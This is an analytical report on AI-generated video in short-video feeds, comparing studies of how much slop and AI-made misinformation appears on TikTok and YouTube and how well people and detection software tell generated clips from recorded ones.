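The motive is uncertain. The content consistently favoured China, and Chinese state-linked groups had used AI newsreaders before Taiwan's 2024 election. But *Inside China's traffic-driven self-media commentary industry that turns clicks into yuan* (Kok and Yew, 2026) reports that independent Chinese commentators mainly want to make money, and that they see sensational stories about foreign countries as low-risk and high-reward. Three million views over nine months would be a poor return for a business with 30 accounts, so a purely commercial motive is less likely, though this could have been a business that failed.

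### Kapwing's count

Kapwing, which sells online video-editing software, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 clips it was shown. It counted 294 of them, or 59%, as AI slop, according to its *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, which uses data from May 2026. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, Kapwing counted 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21%, as AI slop.

These counts come from one account on each app, and the audit by Mosnar and colleagues showed that even accounts that behave identically can receive very different clips. The 500 clips also weren't independent draws, since Baumann and colleagues found that TikTok can detect a user's interest well within that number. Someone deciding whether each clip is AI-generated may linger on the suspicious ones, and the ranking system could treat this as interest. Kapwing doesn't give its viewing times, so it is hard to know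 whether this happened.

Kapwing counted any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations whose script and voice were clearly AI-generated. This definition would include a carefully made AI cartoon that few people would call slop, but miss a generated street scene that the person counting took for real. It also has little to do with whether a video is true, since it would include the one about the ginger cat with the unfaithful wife but not one of a real doctor giving false advice.

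The company gains publicity from a high number, which is a reason to read the method closely but doesn't make the count wrong. But the report does show signs of haste, such as a heading that gives the share of slop for new users as one in three.

*AI Deepfake MCs Are Fooling Millions on TikTok With Fake News* (Cole, 2026) states that roughly 60% of TikTok videos now involve some AI. This seems to be Kapwing's result generalized to all of TikTok, without mentioning that it came from one new account.

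In Kapwing's second exercise, the share of slop varied so much by category that a single average would be misleading. The company checked 10,742 featured videos on the pages for popular hashtags in 20 categories. It classed 57.4% of the videos in the children's category as slop, compared with 35.0% in science and education, 33.8% in health, 1.5% in music and 1.3% in fashion. On the page for #cartoonkids, humans had made three of the 100 videos. A toddler and a teenager who follows fashion could therefore see very different amounts of slop on the same app.

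### Science Feedback's measurement

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) starts with false claims rather than AI-generated content. In October 2025 the non-profit and its partners collected posts from six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, using about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral ("migrants"), and the rest were ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of false claims ("climate scam").

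The team used a language model to remove irrelevant material such as celebrity gossip and sport. They then drew a random sample of 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged the posts, and a second fact-checker in each country reviewed some of them.

Misinformation appeared in 25.0% of the posts on TikTok (95% confidence interval 22.6% to 27.5%) and 12.3% of those on YouTube. The first measurement, in spring 2025, found about 20% on TikTok and 8.5% on YouTube. The keyword list may inflate these shares, since half its terms attract disputed claims. The YouTube figure also covers the platform's videos in general, not just Shorts.

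The fact-checkers then looked for AI-generated images or video in the misinformation and found some in 24% of the TikTok posts and 19% of the YouTube posts. Multiplying the two TikTok shares gives the size of the overlap:

0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06

AI-generated misinformation therefore made up about 6% of the sampled TikTok posts. The same calculation for YouTube gives about 2%.

Even this 6% depends on which posts are counted in the total. Science Feedback divided the number of false posts by the total number of false, credible and unverifiable posts. This left out abusive posts and "borderline" posts, which support a misleading story without making a false claim. With those two categories included in the total, false, borderline and abusive posts together made up 43% on TikTok. From the two percentages, false posts work out to about 19% of the larger total, and AI-generated misinformation to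 about 4.5%.

The overlap also only approximates the share of fabricated videos. A clip that illustrates a false health claim with one AI picture counts towards the 6%, even if it doesn't pretend to record an event. The overlap leaves out old flood footage with a new date, which counts as misinformation but not as AI-generated, and an AI-generated video of a dog rescue, which falls outside all five topics. The fact-checkers judged AI use by eye, so they probably missed some of the most convincing material.

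Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 57% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% of that on YouTube concerned health. The summary also describes a growing number of clips that impersonate real doctors or present invented ones. In the whole sample, AI-generated misinformation had about 34 million views, 69% of them on TikTok.

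Only 16.5% of this material carried a visible AI label. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with no labels on the other platforms. These are probably each platform's contribution to the total, because they add up to about 16.5%. They can't be the rates within each platform, because the overall rate would then be 14% or lower. If they are contributions, the labelled share on TikTok was higher than 14%.

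### Why the percentages don't combine

The table shows each measurement next to its denominator to make them easier to compare. It includes the 2025 search study by Stanusch and colleagues, who checked the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapwing | AI slop | First 500 clips on one new TikTok account | 59% |
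| Kapwing | AI slop | First 500 clips on one new YouTube Shorts account | 21% |
| Stanusch and colleagues | Posts with AI imagery | Top TikTok search results for the hashtags | About 25% |
| Science Feedback | Misinformation | TikTok posts on five topics, weighted by views | 25% |
| Science Feedback | AI-generated material | The misinformation in that TikTok sample | 24% |

It is a coincidence that three of the shares are close to a quarter. The search results included many harmless AI pictures, such as one of Donald Trump as a toddler, while the 25% from Science Feedback included many false claims that didn't involve AI.

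Kapwing's 59% and Science Feedback's 6% come from different kinds of samples, so subtracting one from the other does not give the share of videos that are harmless. Kapwing counted every clip equally, on any subject, while Science Feedback gave popular posts more weight and covered only public affairs. The two TikTok samples were also taken seven months apart, and in that time generators improved and prices fell.

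None of these studies measured the share of fabricated videos in an ordinary feed. Doing so would require a sample of what many real users saw, on all subjects, and tracing the origin of each clip. Of the available figures, the 6% comes closest to measuring deceptive AI content, but it covers only contested subjects in four European countries.

### Engagement and advertising money

Science Feedback also compared accounts that had shared at least two false or misleading posts with accounts that shared almost only credible information. The table gives each group's average number of likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers.

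| Platform | High-credibility accounts | Low-credibility accounts | Other accounts, often sharing opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 38.2 |
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 3.0 |

Low-credibility accounts had about twice the engagement per follower on TikTok and 11 times as much on YouTube. Science Feedback calls this gap the "misinformation premium" and treats it as a sign of how much platforms amplify misleading sources.

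In the TikTok row, the accounts in the last column, which often share opinion, did better than the low-credibility ones. Another explanation may therefore be that a strong personal view or an emotional delivery attracts reactions, whether or not the claims are false. News organisations also post many routine items that few people feel moved to like.

Follower count is an imperfect measure of audience in a feed made up mostly of strangers' clips. On TikTok, high-credibility accounts averaged 893,000 followers and low-credibility accounts 117,000. If each posted a clip that drew 3,000 interactions, the larger account would get 3.4 interactions per 1,000 followers and the smaller one 25.6. When Science Feedback compared accounts of similar size, low-credibility accounts still drew more interactions per follower, so size doesn't explain all of their advantage, but the exact multiples should be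 read with caution.

Some of the engagement may not come from real viewers. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, tested the market for fake engagement and received more than 100,000 likes, views and other interactions from over 30,000 inauthentic accounts. TikTok and Instagram removed only a small share of those accounts. Makers who buy likes for a false video would make its engagement advantage over other videos look larger.

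Even if every like were genuine, the ratio could result from ranking by predicted engagement alone, which would spread false clips further whenever people reacted to them more. To test whether the system also promotes clips because they are false, researchers would have to compare the reach of true and false clips that drew the same reactions from similar viewers.

The evidence on advertising money is thinner. Science Feedback used public signs to infer which accounts received a share of it, after excluding those too small or inactive to qualify. On YouTube, 83 of 103 eligible low-credibility channels (81%) appeared to earn money, compared with 100 of 111 high-credibility channels (90%). On Facebook, the figures were 11 of 51 (22%) and 73 of 144 (51%). Science Feedback could not estimate the figures for TikTok or Instagram, and none of the platforms answered its requests for payment records.

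The YouTube figures are good evidence that channels repeatedly posting false claims seldom lose their advertising income. They don't include how much any channel earned or whether the money came from its false videos. A channel with two false videos and 200 accurate ones would count the same as one that posted only false ones. Platforms also decide separately whether an account may earn money and how widely the feed shows its clips.

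### Removing the producers

Platforms do remove accounts that mass-produce fabricated videos, but often only after many people have watched them. Stanusch and colleagues monitored one such TikTok account, realscarytok, which used logos such as ABC News's to present AI-generated disasters and other invented events as reporting. It had more than 85 million views across 1,333 videos by mid-September 2025 and stayed up for another month. Its maker also had two other accounts.

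By 13 November 2025, 68 of the 383 accounts the team originally identified were no longer accessible. TikTok probably removed some, but owners can also delete or rename their accounts. One account that specialised in explosions and disasters disappeared, then seemed to return under a new username, with its first video dated 11 October.

TikTok shut down two sample accounts from the Singapore network after CNA gave it information about them. The company said the accounts had broken its rules on deceptive behaviour, which cover manipulation campaigns, impersonation and spam.

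YouTube updated its guidelines in July 2025 to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content", and it removed a number of channels in January 2026. The following month, Malay Mail (2026) reported on another CNA investigation, which covered more than 30 channels whose Mandarin videos used computer-generated voices. Some videos claimed that Lee Hsien Loong, Singapore's former prime minister, was about to remove his successor, Lawrence Wong. Several channels had disappeared by then, but new videos were still being uploaded.

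A maker who loses an account can post the same files from another within minutes. Losing followers matters most to makers who need them to qualify for platform payments. Cutting off those payments could therefore discourage these makers more than deleting single clips, but it would do little against people who sell supplements, run scams or want to influence politics.

TikTok began testing a measure against AI spam accounts in July 2026. In November it launched a tool that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The tool could help a minister whose face appears in a fake speech. It would do less about the false newsreaders, because an invented newsreader has no real counterpart who could report the video, and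 a real woman whose face someone has copied may have too few followers to use the tool.

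## How well people can tell generated video from recorded video

Researchers usually show people an equal mix of generated and recorded clips, one at a time, and ask whether each is real or generated. Headlines tend to reduce the result to one figure. For example, the 2025 article *As Good as a Coin Toss* reports that people have "only a 50-50 chance of detecting synthetic media online". Someone could score 50% by guessing, by calling every clip real or by calling every clip fake, and these habits would have very different effects in a feed.

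### Hits and false alarms

When generated clips are rare, a viewer who calls every clip real is right about nearly all of them, so overall accuracy doesn't show whether the viewer can tell the two kinds apart. Researchers using signal detection theory therefore count hits and false alarms separately. A hit is a generated clip that the viewer calls AI, and a false alarm is a recorded clip that the viewer calls AI.

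The two rates are used to calculate two measures. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person separates generated clips from recorded ones. Response tendency, written c, is how much the person favours one answer regardless of the clip. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the two measures as theoretically independent.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

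c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means viewers cannot tell the clips apart. A positive c means they lean towards answering "real", and a negative c towards "AI".

Suppose three people each judge 100 generated and 100 recorded clips.

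| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Trusting | 30 | 10 | 60% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Suspicious | 90 | 70 | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 |

All three viewers have the same accuracy, but the trusting viewer misses 70 of the 100 generated clips, while the suspicious one catches 90 and wrongly labels 70 recorded clips as generated. Both are also better than the neutral viewer at telling the clips apart, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

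Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 recorded and 18 generated clips and concluded that viewers were biased towards assuming a clip was synthetic. Their averages point slightly the other way. Viewers called about 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the recorded ones AI, which is less than half of all the clips, although half were generated. The bias did appear for one kind of scene, nature, where viewers called about 52% of the recorded clips AI.

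The hit rate in that experiment also depended heavily on how the clip was made. Viewers identified 79% of the clips generated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 generated from a written description. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the experiment used only six clips per method and a different model for each.

### Everyday scenes without sound

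In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults in November 2025, with quotas to approximate the US population by age, gender and race. They used 21 pairs of clips about health, the environment and entertainment. Each pair had one clip generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, showing a scene such as someone making avocado toast or driving through a hurricane, and one recorded clip on the same topic from TikTok, YouTube or a news site.

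Each participant saw nine generated and nine recorded clips, but never both versions of the same topic. The clips lasted about seven seconds and played silently on a loop. After each one, participants judged whether it was AI-generated or human-made, rated their certainty from 0% to 100%, and rated how likely they were to share it in a chat with family or friends.

Viewers were right 62.5% of the time. They labeled 61.5% of the generated clips as AI, along with 36.5% of the recorded ones. The average c, which measures bias toward one answer, was 0.024, so as a group they favored neither answer. The average d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of clip apart, was 0.66. A viewer with that score would be expected to pick out the generated clip about 68% of the time when shown one of each side by side.

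These averages depend on the choice of clips as well as on the viewers. The team discarded generated videos that looked artificial overall, then ran a pilot test and dropped clips that were too hard or too easy. In the pilot, accuracy on the clips they kept ranged from 25% to 88%, so a different selection could have moved the average by several points. Viewers were also more accurate on entertainment clips (65.9%) than on environment clips (57.8%).

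### Three kinds of overconfidence

In a Verasight poll of 1,000 US adults, also from November 2025, 71% said they were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated videos (*AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*). Whether they are overconfident depends on what they are confident about. Xue and colleagues compared three kinds of confidence with actual performance.

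| Form | What participants judged | Average judgement | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Share of clips they would get right | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| Overplacement | Their rank among 100 American adults | 62.8 | 50.0 |
| Overprecision | Their certainty about each clip | 63.7% | 62.5% |

On average, people predicted their own score almost perfectly but ranked themselves nearly 13 places too high, and only the error in rank was statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because they were asked how they ranked among American adults, but the researchers ranked them against the other participants. If people who take online studies are better than average at spotting AI, some of them were right to rank themselves highly.

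Individual errors were large, even though the averages were good. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% of the clips right but had expected 59%, and the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right but had expected 64%. Luck accounts for part of this pattern. With 18 clips each, the scores of people with identical ability would have a standard deviation of around 11 percentage points, and the observed standard deviation was 13.7. The bottom quarter therefore includes many people who were unlucky, and they would probably score closer to their expectations on a second test.

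Each of the three forms of overconfidence, taken alone, was associated with greater willingness to share. But people who are overconfident in one way tend to be overconfident in the others, and when Xue and colleagues put all three into one statistical model, only overprecision still had a clear link to sharing. People whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher, or about 20 percentage points more excess certainty, rated their willingness to share 0.33 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale where the mean rating was only 2.44.

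Viewers who were overly certain of their judgments were more willing to share clips they took to be human-made and less willing to share clips they took to be AI-generated. They were also more inclined to call clips human-made. A fabricated video could plausibly reach a family chat this way, shared by someone who is sure it is real.

All of these links are correlations, since the experiment did not change participants' confidence to test the effect on sharing. Participants also gave their judgement, certainty and sharing intention within seconds of one another, so one answer may have influenced the next. Sharing an AI clip is not necessarily a mistake, since people share videos they know are fake because they are funny.

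People who reported using AI tools more and knowing more about AI did better than others, but they overestimated their ability by more. Older participants were also more overconfident on all three measures. A later section discusses this finding with the other evidence on age.

### Did people beat the software?

Two publications from 2026 seem to disagree about whether people detect deepfake videos better than software does. In February, the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* reported that people outperform AI on videos. In September, *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reported that both people and detectors performed close to chance.

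The Florida announcement is based on experiments reported in *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In the video experiment, 1,901 students watched 35 real and 35 fake ten-second clips of strangers talking. About half of the students watched with sound and the rest without. The clips came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection published in 2020, and the fakes were mostly face swaps.

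Shykula and colleagues used a new collection of wholly generated clips, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each clip shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The team estimates that 118 volunteers took part, mostly students at technical universities. They watched five-second silent clips from this collection mixed with clips from two others, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2, which consist largely of altered or animated faces.

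The table shows the human results on one scale. The values in the last two columns come from applying the formulas above to the group percentages, so they may differ slightly from an average of individual scores.

| Clips | Fakes caught | Real clips called fake | Accuracy with equal numbers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, face swaps | 50% | 25% | 63% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| DF26, wholly generated | 52.6% | 24.0% | 64% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
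| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 75% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 71% | 1.13 | 0.04 |

People performed almost identically in the two supposedly conflicting experiments. The Florida announcement says that they were right "about two-thirds of the time", rounding up an overall accuracy of 63%. In the experiment by Shykula and colleagues, viewers called 52.6% of the fakes fake, but only 24% of the real clips. They therefore did clearly better than guessing, which would produce similar rates for both, although Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as barely above chance.

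That 24% is the better benchmark for a generated clip with no visible flaw, and LTX 2.3 roughly met it. The share of clips that viewers caught ranged from 25.2% for those LTX 2.3 made from the first frame of a real video to 76.5% for those from Grok Imagine 1.0. A single figure for "AI video" averages over these differences, and the choice of generator can matter more than the viewer's skill.

The same viewers caught many more of the altered faces than of the wholly generated clips, so the type of fake clearly makes a difference. Their false alarms hardly changed, which means they had not become more trusting; there was less to notice in the generated clips. The age of the video explains much less. The Florida face swaps were at least five years old and still fooled people half the time. In the DF26 experiment, viewers caught 47.6% of the clips from Celeb-DF v2, another face-swap collection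 from 2020, although this is based on only 84 answers. Old face swaps may still fool people because a good one leaves the body, the room and the camera movement unchanged.

The two studies mostly agree about software too, which did badly in both. The better of the two Florida detectors scored 49%, labeling 83% of the fake videos and 86% of the real ones as fake. Both detectors' designs date from 2018 or 2019, and Pehlivanoglu and colleagues excluded detectors trained on the collection that the test clips came from. That is a fair test of how software handles unfamiliar material, but it doesn't show that people would beat the best available detector.

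Shykula and colleagues tested nine newer detectors, all trained on face manipulations from 2019. They measured the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on CelebDF++, but only between 44.0% and 69.7% on the wholly generated clips. The type of video matters a great deal here because wholly generated clips lack the seams of a pasted face, which the software has learned to find.

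In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) found the same drop with a different set of generated people. Face-based detectors lost 27 points on average on a similar scale, and another 23 when the team heavily compressed the files. A clip that several apps have already re-encoded is therefore likely to be harder to check.

Training on newer material can recover some of the loss. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator, its score on Veo 3.1 rose from 76.6% to 95.6%, and its average across all the generators from 76.0% to 82.3%. Training on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 72.3%. The "near chance" result therefore partly reflects old training data, and a detector's score can vary widely with the clips used to train it.

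People outperform automated detectors by a wider margin on amateur footage. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) asked volunteers to film themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, then swapped their faces using publicly available tools. People judged 78.4% of these videos correctly, while 95 detectors averaged 53.7%. On a standard set of deepfakes made from YouTube footage, the figures were 74.3% and 61.0%. The fakes were face swaps, so people may not have the same advantage with, for example, a video of a flood generated from a text prompt.

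Most of people's errors were missed fakes, while most of the software's errors were real videos flagged as fake. In the DF26 results, for example, viewers caught LTX clips only a quarter of the time, though these clips were among the easier ones for several detectors.

### What a judgement is worth in a feed

Nearly all of these experiments use equal numbers of real and fake clips, but a feed can contain any mixture. The mixture affects how likely a clip is to be fake when a viewer judges it fake, even if the viewer's ability stays the same.

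Xue and colleagues report an average d′ of 0.66 and an average c of 0.024. A viewer with those averages would judge about 62% of generated clips and 36% of recorded clips to be AI. The table applies those rates to 1,000 clips in two feeds, one with 20% generated clips and the other with 59%. Those shares are close to Kapwing's counts of AI slop on new YouTube Shorts and TikTok accounts.

| | 20% generated | 59% generated |
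|---|---|---|
| Generated clips called AI | 124 of 200 | 366 of 590 |
| Recorded clips called AI | 288 of 800 | 148 of 410 |
| Chance that a clip called AI is generated | 124 ÷ 412 = 30% | 366 ÷ 514 = 71% |
| Chance that a clip called real is recorded | 512 ÷ 588 = 87% | 262 ÷ 486 = 54% |

In the first feed, seven out of ten clips that viewers call generated are actually recorded, because recorded clips are so much more common. A viewer who assumed every clip was recorded would judge 80% of them correctly, compared with 64% for a viewer who tries to tell them apart. In the second feed, a clip that a viewer calls generated usually is, but one that a viewer calls real is only slightly more likely to be recorded than generated.

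Becoming more trusting would make a viewer's accusations only somewhat more accurate. If the viewer in the first feed kept the same d′ but had a c of 0.90, 39% of their accusations would be right instead of 30%, but they would miss 72% of the generated clips. Even with the much higher d′ of 1.35 that viewers achieved on CelebDF++, and no bias toward either answer, only 43% would be right.

This illustration uses sample averages and does not predict how anyone will do on an actual app. Kapwing counted clips that its staff could recognise as AI, whereas Xue and colleagues had removed the obvious ones from their test, so viewers would probably spot more than 62% of the clips Kapwing counted. Individual viewers also vary widely.

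People may also become more or less willing to call a video fake when fakes become rarer or more common. Caruso and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people searched for targets such as weapons in luggage. When targets became rare, people grew more reluctant to report one, and misses rose from around 10% to as much as 30–40%. This happens mainly when people learn after each answer whether they were right. Without such feedback the shift can disappear, and in some sorting tasks it reverses. Viewers rarely learn whether a clip in their feed was real, so it is hard to know which way their judgements would shift.

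### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments know that some clips are fake, and they have to say whether they think a clip is real. Nobody asks viewers to do this in a feed, so they can watch a generated clip to the end without judging whether it is real.

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, used eye tracking to study how being asked whether a video is AI-generated changes the way people watch it. Forty people first watched 20 five-second clips and described each in a sentence. They then watched another 20 and said whether each was AI-generated, with 66.4% accuracy. Veo 3.1 generated half of the clips in each part.

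In one generated clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while a second stick appears from nowhere on the apparatus beside it. When people were just watching, they looked mostly at the balloon and then at the remains on the table. When they were checking for AI, they spread their attention more widely and looked more at the extra stick. Across the generated clips, checking also led to longer eye movements and less time spent looking at each place. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to these differences, but the balloon clip suggests how a viewer could miss a visible error.

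Asking people whether a video has been altered can also make them suspicious. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people who saw an unaltered video said, when asked, that it had been digitally altered. People in laboratory studies may therefore correctly identify more fabricated videos, but also wrongly flag more real ones, than they would during ordinary scrolling.

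Other conditions in a feed make detection harder. Josephs and co-authors (2023) found that rare fakes, short clips, poor picture quality and divided attention each made people more likely to fall for a deepfake. Someone watching a blurry six-second clip while cooking faces several of these conditions at once. The deepfakes in the study, however, dated from 2023 or earlier.

It is less clear that lack of time explains people's mistakes. In the DF26 experiment, the median correct answer took 6.5 seconds and the median wrong answer took 8.7. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) also took longer over wrong answers, at 11.7 seconds on average. This is probably because people hesitate over difficult clips. Many feed clips last long enough for viewers to judge them, if they think to do so.

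Viewers scrolling a feed also have clues that the experiments remove. Xue and colleagues muted their clips partly because the sound on many generated ones obviously didn't match the picture, a mismatch that might have given those fakes away. Shykula and colleagues rejected real clips with any text on the screen and made sure that the commercial generators' clips carried no visible watermark. In an app, viewers would have the sound, the caption, the account name and perhaps a label. The maker of a deceptive video controls most of these, so the same clues that can expose a fake can also make it more convincing.

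Viewers may also know something about the person on the screen. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, participants judged whether clips authentically showed a named person. They were right 80.8% of the time overall and rejected 73.3% of the fakes. The better score could be due to different clips and viewers, but people who know how a politician normally talks have an advantage they wouldn't have with an invented newsreader.

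Comments show viewers other people's judgements, which could help a lot. When Postiglione and colleagues combined the ratings of about six people per video, giving more weight to those who did well on other videos, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 89.0% on the YouTube deepfakes and from 78.4% to 92.8% on the home recordings. But those people rated the videos independently, whereas commenters can read what others have written before they reply, and nobody gives extra weight to the commenters who are usually right.

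## How viewers judge and protect themselves while scrolling

Viewers leave no record of most of what they decide about a clip while scrolling at home. The main exception is comments, which show what people noticed and how they argued about it, though commenters may differ from the larger number who just watch.

### Comments in an app where everything was generated

Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, read 254 English comments on 41 videos in OpenAI's Sora app, where every video was AI-generated. They used only videos with at least ten comments and excluded very short comments. The 41 videos must have had at least 410 comments in total, so the analysis omits more than a third of them, probably including the quickest reactions. It sorts the comments into themes without counting them, so it can't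 show how common each reaction was.

Commenters often checked the physics. They praised a shadow that moved correctly as the camera panned, a reflection on a floor, and the splash of a beer bottle landing on a moving wave. Others caught mistakes, such as a duck with hands. Viewers on Sora could already know that the clips were generated, so they were judging how well the clips were made. On TikTok, a correct shadow would be a reason to believe a clip was real, and these comments suggest that a 2025 generator could already produce one.

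Several people also wrote that they had thought a clip was real until they remembered that they were using an app that shows only AI video. One had been wondering how the people in a house would react before realising that they didn't exist. If people can forget this in such an app, they can forget it more easily in a feed that also includes real video.

Some commenters also doubted each other. They thought the replies under a video were so alike that bots must have written them, and they found religious sermons under a video of an AI-generated cat odd. Others worried about people outside the app, with one predicting that a clip would fool "some Facebook moms" and another worrying about their own mother.

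These people had chosen an AI video app, and many wanted to make clips themselves. They probably knew more about generated video than an ordinary TikTok viewer and had less reason to mind it.

### What Reddit users mean by AI slop

Li and Banks studied a more hostile group. They collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop", written on six Reddit forums between January 2023 and 7 October 2025. One researcher sorted them into themes, and the other reviewed the result. A post could count towards more than one theme.

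| Theme | Posts and comments | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted bodies, cruelty, senseless plots, falsehoods, no human maker |
| Platforms pushing it | 110 | Flooded feeds, useless controls, suspicious numbers of likes |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming makers and executives, warning of social harm, blocking, quitting |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment, nostalgia for the older internet |

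The users' definition of slop derived from these themes is AI-generated content that audiences argue about, that has something wrong with it, and that platforms' business methods help to spread.

Users criticized slop more often for distorted visuals (108 posts) and immoral scenes, such as kittens in a blender (92), than for invented facts (39). Someone who watches for slop by looking for a third leg or a cruel plot may miss a well-made, plausible fake of a flood.

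Many posters believed the feed was forcing these clips on them. Some had pressed "Not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, and the clips kept coming. One was sure the system was "actually coded to send me that". No poster could inspect the code, and the posts don't show how long they watched the clips. The system may not single out slop at all. Li and Banks cite a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, who said the company treats it the same as content made by people.

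Many users also enjoy AI videos. They express enjoyment in 68 of the posts and complain about flooded feeds in 43, and even these forums exist partly for laughing at AI's failures. A viewer who is enjoying a funny cat video has no particular reason to ask where it came from.

The sample over-represents people who care enough about AI content to argue about it and who know the insulting name for it. It also ends a week after Sora 2 came out, so many of the complaints about melted faces apply to older generators.

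### Judging the clip itself

On r/RealOrAI, another Reddit forum, members post pictures, videos and sound clips for others to judge, and anyone who calls an item AI must give a reason. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) used language models to classify the arguments in 10,745 comments from the year to April 2026. The members are volunteers who enjoy detection, so they probably check more carefully than most viewers.

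About 70% of the comments named a concrete detail, such as a warped hand, an impossible background or a voice out of sync with the lips. Looking for flaws takes attention, often a second viewing, and some idea of the mistakes that current generators make. It catches generated videos with noticeable errors, but not relabelled or staged footage.

The same kind of detail can also be used to argue that an item is AI or that it is real. One member took garbled lettering as proof of AI, and another took legible lettering as proof of a real camera. Commenters who discussed lettering or lighting called the item AI about 53% of the time, the same rate as for all comments. Some members trusted film grain and other natural imperfections, but people who make fakes can imitate those. For example, Xue and colleagues generated a hurricane video for their detection test in the style of poor handheld footage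 shot through a car windscreen.

Around one in five comments argued from plausibility instead. This requires some knowledge of the world and a moment to ask who would have filmed the scene and why nobody else did. A tower collapsing in a city centre, for example, should appear in dozens of videos from different angles. Asking these questions helps with staged and relabelled clips as well as generated ones, so it is more useful than checking whether a hand has the right number of fingers.

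Judging a video by its plausibility works badly on modest fakes. A man pulling a dog out of a river is a plausible scene, and the fake newsreaders who attacked Singapore often started from a true event. Viewers who rely on plausibility will also reject some genuine recordings, because real events can look absurd. Specialist knowledge may help. About 4% of the commenters claimed to have some, for example as nurses or horse owners, and only 35% of that group called the item AI.

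### Checking the account and looking for another source

Opening the profile of the account that posted a video takes a few seconds and interrupts the feed, but it could be one of the better checks for mass-produced clips. Most of the AI-generated videos that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok came from accounts that posted almost nothing else, so a viewer who is unsure about one clip might recognise it as AI-generated after seeing ten from the same account.

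The caption is also worth reading, because TikTok lets creators disclose AI-generated content with a hashtag, a sticker or a line in the description instead of the official AI label.

But profiles can mislead viewers. Thirty clips of the same invented newsreader may make her look like a working journalist, and a copied logo makes an account look like it belongs to a news organization. When an ordinary person reposts a fake, nothing about their profile looks unusual. A new account is also weak evidence that a video is fake, since honest people open accounts too.

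Searching for another source takes the most effort. The viewer has to leave the app and look for the event in the news, or run a still from the video through an image search. This is the only one of these checks that can show a "live" flood happened four years ago, and it doesn't depend on how good the generator was. But a scene generated this morning has no original to find. A search that finds nothing may mean that the event never happened or that reporters haven't arrived yet, and viewers can mistake copies of the fake on other apps for confirmation.

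Only 3.9% of the comments on r/RealOrAI traced an item to its source. The forum partly discourages this by barring members from revealing the answer on some posts. Fewer than a third of the commenters who traced a source concluded that the item was AI. Searching for the source seems to be mostly a way to confirm that a recording is real, because a search settles the question only if it finds the original.

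### Comments as a shared check

Viewers can read the comments to see whether someone else has already looked into the video. This takes only a tap, and a single link to the original can save thousands of people from searching for it themselves.

r/RealOrAI offers a test of how well this works. On some posts the submitter already knows the answer and sends it privately to the forum's software, which reveals it after 12 hours. Elmas compared the members' overall opinion with the answer on 285 such posts, most of them photographs, and found it right 72.3% of the time. The members missed 24 of 119 AI items (20%) and wrongly accused 55 of 166 real ones (33%). On the 44 posts marked as video, they missed 3 of 21 and wrongly accused 8 of 23.

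Those rates give a d′ of about 1.27, nearly twice the 0.66 of the individual viewers tested by Xue and colleagues, though the comparison is rough because the material was so different. The c is about −0.20, which means members leaned towards answering "AI", and this lean grew over the year. They became significantly more likely to label real items as AI and probably somewhat better at identifying AI items, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

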